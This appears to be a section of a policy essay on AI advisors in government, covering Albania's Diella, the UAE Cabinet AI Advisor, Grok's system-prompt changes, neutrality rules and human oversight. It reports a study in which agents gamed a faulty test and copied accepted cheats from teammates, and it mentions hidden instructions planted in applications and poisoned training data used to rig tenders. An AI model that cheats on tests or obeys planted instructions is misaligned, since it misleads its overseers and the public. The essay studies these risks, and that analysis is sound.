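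AI advisors can fail to represent their assigned values even before they talk to each other. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had three models play about 1,200 people whose values came from the World Values Survey. In about 4,000 conversations, more than half of these characters failed from the start to express their assigned values, and only 2% to 7% drifted later. They talked in pairs and didn't have to produce a joint answer, which may be why so few drifted. A city should therefore test its advisors both before and after their first meeting.

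### How misconduct spreads

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could report the fault or, against their instructions, cheat by writing code just to pass the test.

When agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This effect partly carried over to a second problem whose record was still empty. There, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty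 record.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents prevented cheating better than these rejections did, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

The effect also varied by model. One accepted cheat raised cheating to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna but only to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which a Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so these rankings may not hold in other settings.

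All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but a council may face a similar problem. If the prosperity agent wins a vote with an inflated passenger forecast and the minutes record its success, the other agents may learn to inflate their own forecasts. Removing the forecast from the shared record would probably be safer than leaving it there marked "rejected".

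### Voting before talking

A council can avoid much of this if its members vote before they read one another's answers. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with debate on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
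| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of debate, in which agents move towards each answer in proportion to how many of their peers gave it. If every agent is 60% confident in the right answer, about 60% of the answers each one reads will be right, so its expected confidence after the debate is still 60%. Individual agents may become more or less accurate, but debate alone doesn't improve them on average.

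But the copies all had the same information, while each agent in Mansuri's experiments had a clue the others needed. A city whose agents all read the same files could just collect their votes. If only the environment agent has the wetland survey, the others have to see it before anyone votes on a forecast.

An early vote records each agent's position before discussion can change it, though on questions of value it can't show who is right. The city could have every agent submit a ranking with reasons, then let them exchange evidence and rank the projects again. The mayor would receive both sets of rankings. If the environment agent switched its support from the park to the rail link after reading a new wetland survey, she could check the survey. The agent may have just yielded to the others if it switched without citing anything new.

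## Who appoints the advisors, and who answers for the decision?

However a government uses AI advisors, somebody has to buy them, write their instructions and take the blame for bad decisions. Albania and the United Arab Emirates have both given AI systems a formal place at the top of government, and in both countries the people who receive the systems' advice also control the systems.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

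Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use government services online. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced it would become minister for public procurement. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), it was to assess every bid independently, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". The government then showed parliament a video in which Diella's avatar claimed to have "no personal ambition or interests" (Semini, Associated Press, 2025).

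This is the simplest argument for an impartial AI. Software can't want a bribe, but the people who control it can.

Diella was never legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution allows only natural persons in the cabinet. The president's decree left Diella off the list of ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. An IT specialist told DW in October 2025 that Diella was still "just a chatbot", and the government had given no details of its training data or human supervision.

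AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, is also under the prime minister's authority, according to Tirana Times. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and have charged the director and deputy director. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that nobody had yet been indicted and that the contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The case is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella, but it shows why bidders might not trust an AI even though it has no interests of its own.

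An AI could make corruption easier to hide. Officials who rig a tender by hand risk being found out. Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a system nobody can audit would remove much of that risk. Someone could favour certain bidders without leaving a trace by changing the code or planting misleading examples in the training data.

Rama's plans now give Diella less power. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a transcript from the government's Media and Information Agency, describes the new procurement system he presented on 17 November 2026. Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers and oversee technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join it. Losing bidders could check each step by hand, and a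 human would make the decision.

Work on the new system was only about to start. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister had earlier said the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by the following autumn, apparently in 2027. Albania first promised an AI governor and now promises an AI advisor, but it has apparently not used either to judge a tender.

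Gjoni would be a second assistant, but Rama presented it as a way to share Diella's work, not to check it. He has also promised 83 assistants for members of parliament. Euronews' *Albania’s AI minister is ‘pregnant’ with 83 digital assistants, prime minister says* (2025) reports that they would take notes, suggest how to respond to bills, and tell absent members whom to "counterattack". Gulf News' *Albania’s AI 'minister' Diella 'pregnant' with 83 digital children* says all 83 would go to members of Rama's Socialist Party. Brown Political Review objects that this gives the governing party an unfair advantage. Giving assistants to the opposition too would be an easy remedy. As a precedent, Britain has paid for opposition parties' parliamentary work since 1975.

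### The United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 the Emirati prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026 (The National, 2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet approved a more elaborate system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, made up of 32 specialised AI advisors.

According to the Dubai Media Office's official account, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal and compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities. They make recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources" and follow up on decisions around the clock. The National (2026) adds that the system links new topics to past Cabinet decisions and presents final recommendations on each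 subject.

In 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), Sami Abdelnour, an outside expert, described one way to divide the work. Different assistants could study a policy's effects on the budget, growth, families and the environment, and the system could point out the trade-offs. Humans would still balance the priorities and answer for the decision.

The 32 advisors are specialists rather than rivals. An environmental specialist estimates how much damage a rail link would do to a wetland, while a plural advisor for the environment would also give that damage a high weight. The government has announced one set of national priorities for all 32. They also rely on the same list of approved sources, so if an official left out a critical survey, all 32 might fail to mention it.

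Emirati experts quoted in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) say the system will not replace human decisions, and one calls for clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. But the Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of the AI advisor and agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks). That support could range from drafting the text of a decision to preparing approvals that ministers hardly read, which would in effect let the advisor govern.

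Abu Dhabi already automates some small decisions. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says that TAMM 4.0, a public services platform, includes "predictive decision processing for routine approvals and compliance checks". For decisions like these, accurate records and a right of appeal matter more than rival views.

| System | Task | Who is in charge | Rival views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella and Gjoni | Overseeing tenders (planned) | Albania's prime minister | None announced |
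| 83 parliamentary assistants | Notes and advice (planned) | Albania's government | Ruling party only |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Assessing proposals and following up decisions | The UAE Cabinet | Specialists with shared priorities |
| TAMM 4.0 | Public services and routine approvals | Abu Dhabi's government | None announced |

### Capturing a single advisor

A single advisor has one owner, one set of weights and one point of failure. In the city example, the advisor with equal weights recommends the housing. If its owner moved three percentage points of weight from equality to prosperity, the rail link would score higher, at 5.63 to 5.58 for the housing. Few residents would notice such a change, and the owner could defend it as a technical adjustment.

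Owners have already changed the political views a model expresses. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question, and began publishing those instructions. In July 2025, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction.

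Some changes were less obvious. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). Grok's answers to more than half of them moved to the right between May and July.

Outsiders caught these changes because Grok answers questions in public and has millions of users. A cabinet's private advisor might have twenty users, none of whom could compare its answers with those of last month's version. An independent auditor could keep a secret set of test cases and run them after every update. The auditor would need access to the version ministers use, including its instructions and its list of approved sources.

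### Can a government require neutrality?

The United States has tried to prevent slanted advice through its purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model's answers must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into those answers. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay the cost of removing the system.

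In guidance issued that December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into their contracts. Agencies also have to ask suppliers for basic documentation and give users a way to report answers that violate the principles.

Although the order could protect a government from a supplier's agenda, it does little to protect the public from the government's own. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and includes "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" in its list of unwanted concepts. Many Americans think these concepts describe real problems. A later president could keep the same wording and name different dogmas. Suppliers that depend on federal contracts would then have a reason to adjust their models after each election.

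The order does not rule out plural advisors, because it allows partisan judgements when the user asks for them or can readily see them. An environment advisor with a published weighting would seem to qualify, but not a supposedly impartial advisor with a hidden one. This distinction is sensible, because an official can take into account a bias she knows about.

### Capturing a panel

Several advisors are harder to capture than one only if different people control them. Suppose three organisations each run one advisor, and each organisation independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The city's protection then depends on what a corrupt organisation wants and how the city decides.

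| What the corrupt group wants | Advisors it needs | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| To control a single advisor | 1 of 1 | 10% |
| To win a majority vote | 2 of 3 | 2.8% |
| To hide a fact known to all three | 3 of 3 | 0.1% |
| To block a decision that must be unanimous | 1 of 3 | 27.1% |

Three advisors protect best against hidden evidence, because one honest advisor can reveal it. If the city requires unanimity, three advisors make obstruction easier, and even an honest panel can deadlock. But if one agency runs all three, as AKSHI might, every figure in the table becomes 10%.

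Whoever chooses the panel can change its decision without corrupting any of its members. Suppose the mayor adds a "jobs advisor" with the same weights as the prosperity advisor. The average scores become 6.15 for the rail link, 5.90 for the housing and 4.13 for the park, so rail wins instead of housing. Each advisor is honest, and the mayor can say she has broadened the debate.

If the four advisors vote instead, the rail link beats the housing by three votes to one and ties with the park. The chair's casting vote can then make the rail link the overall winner. If the chair votes for the park, the old cycle returns, and the order of the votes decides the result. Adding a fourth advisor has therefore given power to the chair and to whoever sets the agenda.

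The city could limit this by fixing the number of advisors, the voting rule and the tie-break before anyone knows which projects are on the list. It could also let different groups on the elected council each appoint an advisor, and have a separate body check that all the advisors get the same files. Small groups without seats would still have nobody to speak for them.

### Four views of legitimate authority

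Even an advisor that nobody has captured may lack the authority to settle public questions. The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra offers a qualified defence of AI rule in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). Sætra imagines an AI that is far better than people at devising policies, and considers objections about participation, machines' lack of morality, transparency and accountability. Sætra concludes that none of these objections is decisive as long as people set society's fundamental goals and keep the means to control the system. People might even participate more meaningfully if they debated goals and left the technical details to a machine.

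Goals and details are hard to separate, because the choice among the city's projects depends on the weights. If residents set the weights too, they have made much of the political decision themselves, but if the AI sets them, it is doing more than working out details. Artan Fuga, a member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, made a broader version of this objection, telling DW that putting technical rationality above political accountability risks "erasing democracy itself".

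Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that one system should hold this authority. In their theory of appropriateness, they favour an ecosystem with many sources of authority. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), they question the assumption that reasonable people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They treat lasting disagreement as normal, and argue that communities should be able to adapt AI systems to their own norms and that several overlapping bodies should govern those systems.

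This, like a choice among systems, works best where communities can decide separately. Overlapping authorities can also blame one another. If a national agency supplied the model, a region adapted it and the city wrote the profile, residents might struggle to find out who caused a bad recommendation.

Another argument against a single moral operating system for a whole society is that its mistakes would be hard to discover. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended free discussion partly by arguing that an accepted opinion may be wrong, and that even a true one becomes a dead dogma if nobody contests it. An AI that advised every ministry, school and court could spread one view of fairness so widely that few officials would have to defend it. But a society also needs some common rules. If a tax office assessed each person using an advisor that person had chosen, it would treat similar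 people differently. Competing advisors can help legislators debate a tax law before it passes, and the tax office can then apply that law to everyone.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes having AI models compete, with humans checking them. In a September 2025 post on X, he warned that if one AI allocated money, people would fill their applications with hidden instructions telling it to pay them. He would instead let anyone enter a model in an open market, where anyone could call for a spot check and a human jury would judge the result. Outsiders would have a reason to look for errors, and a trick that fooled one model might not fool the others.

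For tenders, this is more promising than a single Diella, but random checks alone would not be enough. If a jury examined 2% of decisions, it would have an 87% chance of catching a model that cheated 100 times, but only a 2% chance of catching one that cheated on a single enormous contract. Letting anyone demand a check helps because the bidders who lose an enormous contract have a strong reason to ask for one. Rama's promise that losing bidders can inspect the process works the same way, though inspection is less useful if the same government also rules on their complaints.

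A jury can tell whether a model misread a bid. But on questions of value, the jury's own values would determine which models did well, so whoever selected the jurors would have much of the power the model's owner used to have. Drawing jurors at random from the population would be fairer than letting the market's largest investors choose them.

### When a human signs the decision

Albania and the Emirates both say that humans will decide. That promise is important, but it can mean little in practice. From 2014, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a person's category, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

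In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies on human oversight. He argues that people are generally bad at the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for the human overseer who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

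Prime Minister Rama is in a different position from a job centre clerk because he chose Diella, controls the agency that built it and has legal responsibility for it. But an official who signs 500 tender decisions a month on Diella's advice might be in the clerk's position. To judge whether such an official really decides, auditors could time each review and insert some deliberately flawed recommendations to see how many get through.

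Having several advisors makes it harder for leaders to approve a recommendation without thinking, but it also gives them another way to avoid responsibility. Each of the city's three projects is one advisor's first choice, so the mayor could pick the one her donors want and truthfully say that an AI recommended it. With a single advisor, she would have that excuse only for the housing project.

People sometimes follow advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In one experiment, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. That was shortly after a scandal over false accusations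 of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made officials more careful. The evidence is mixed, and it concerns decisions about individuals, not national policies.

A single advisor doesn't prevent selective use either. The mayor can reword the question until she likes the answer, publish only the reports that help her, or replace the system. The city could make this harder by recording every question and publishing the first answers alongside any later ones, except when there is a good reason for secrecy.

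The British government has a useful procedure for disagreements between ministers and human advisors. The senior official responsible for a department's spending must object if a minister's plan is, for example, poor value for money. The minister can still go ahead, but only by giving a written direction, which the government normally publishes. Responsibility for that decision then passes from the official to the minister.

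A mayor with AI advisors could follow a similar rule. She would publish her own weights before seeing any recommendation. If she then chose a project that didn't follow from them, she would have to say whether she had changed her weights, doubted a forecast or had another reason. The rule would apply equally whether she had one advisor or several, and she would still be free to change her mind.

A published record of the advisors' disagreements is most useful where residents can act on it. Albanians could use it when deciding whether to vote against Rama's party. It would also inform Emiratis, but they can't vote out the Cabinet that makes the decisions.
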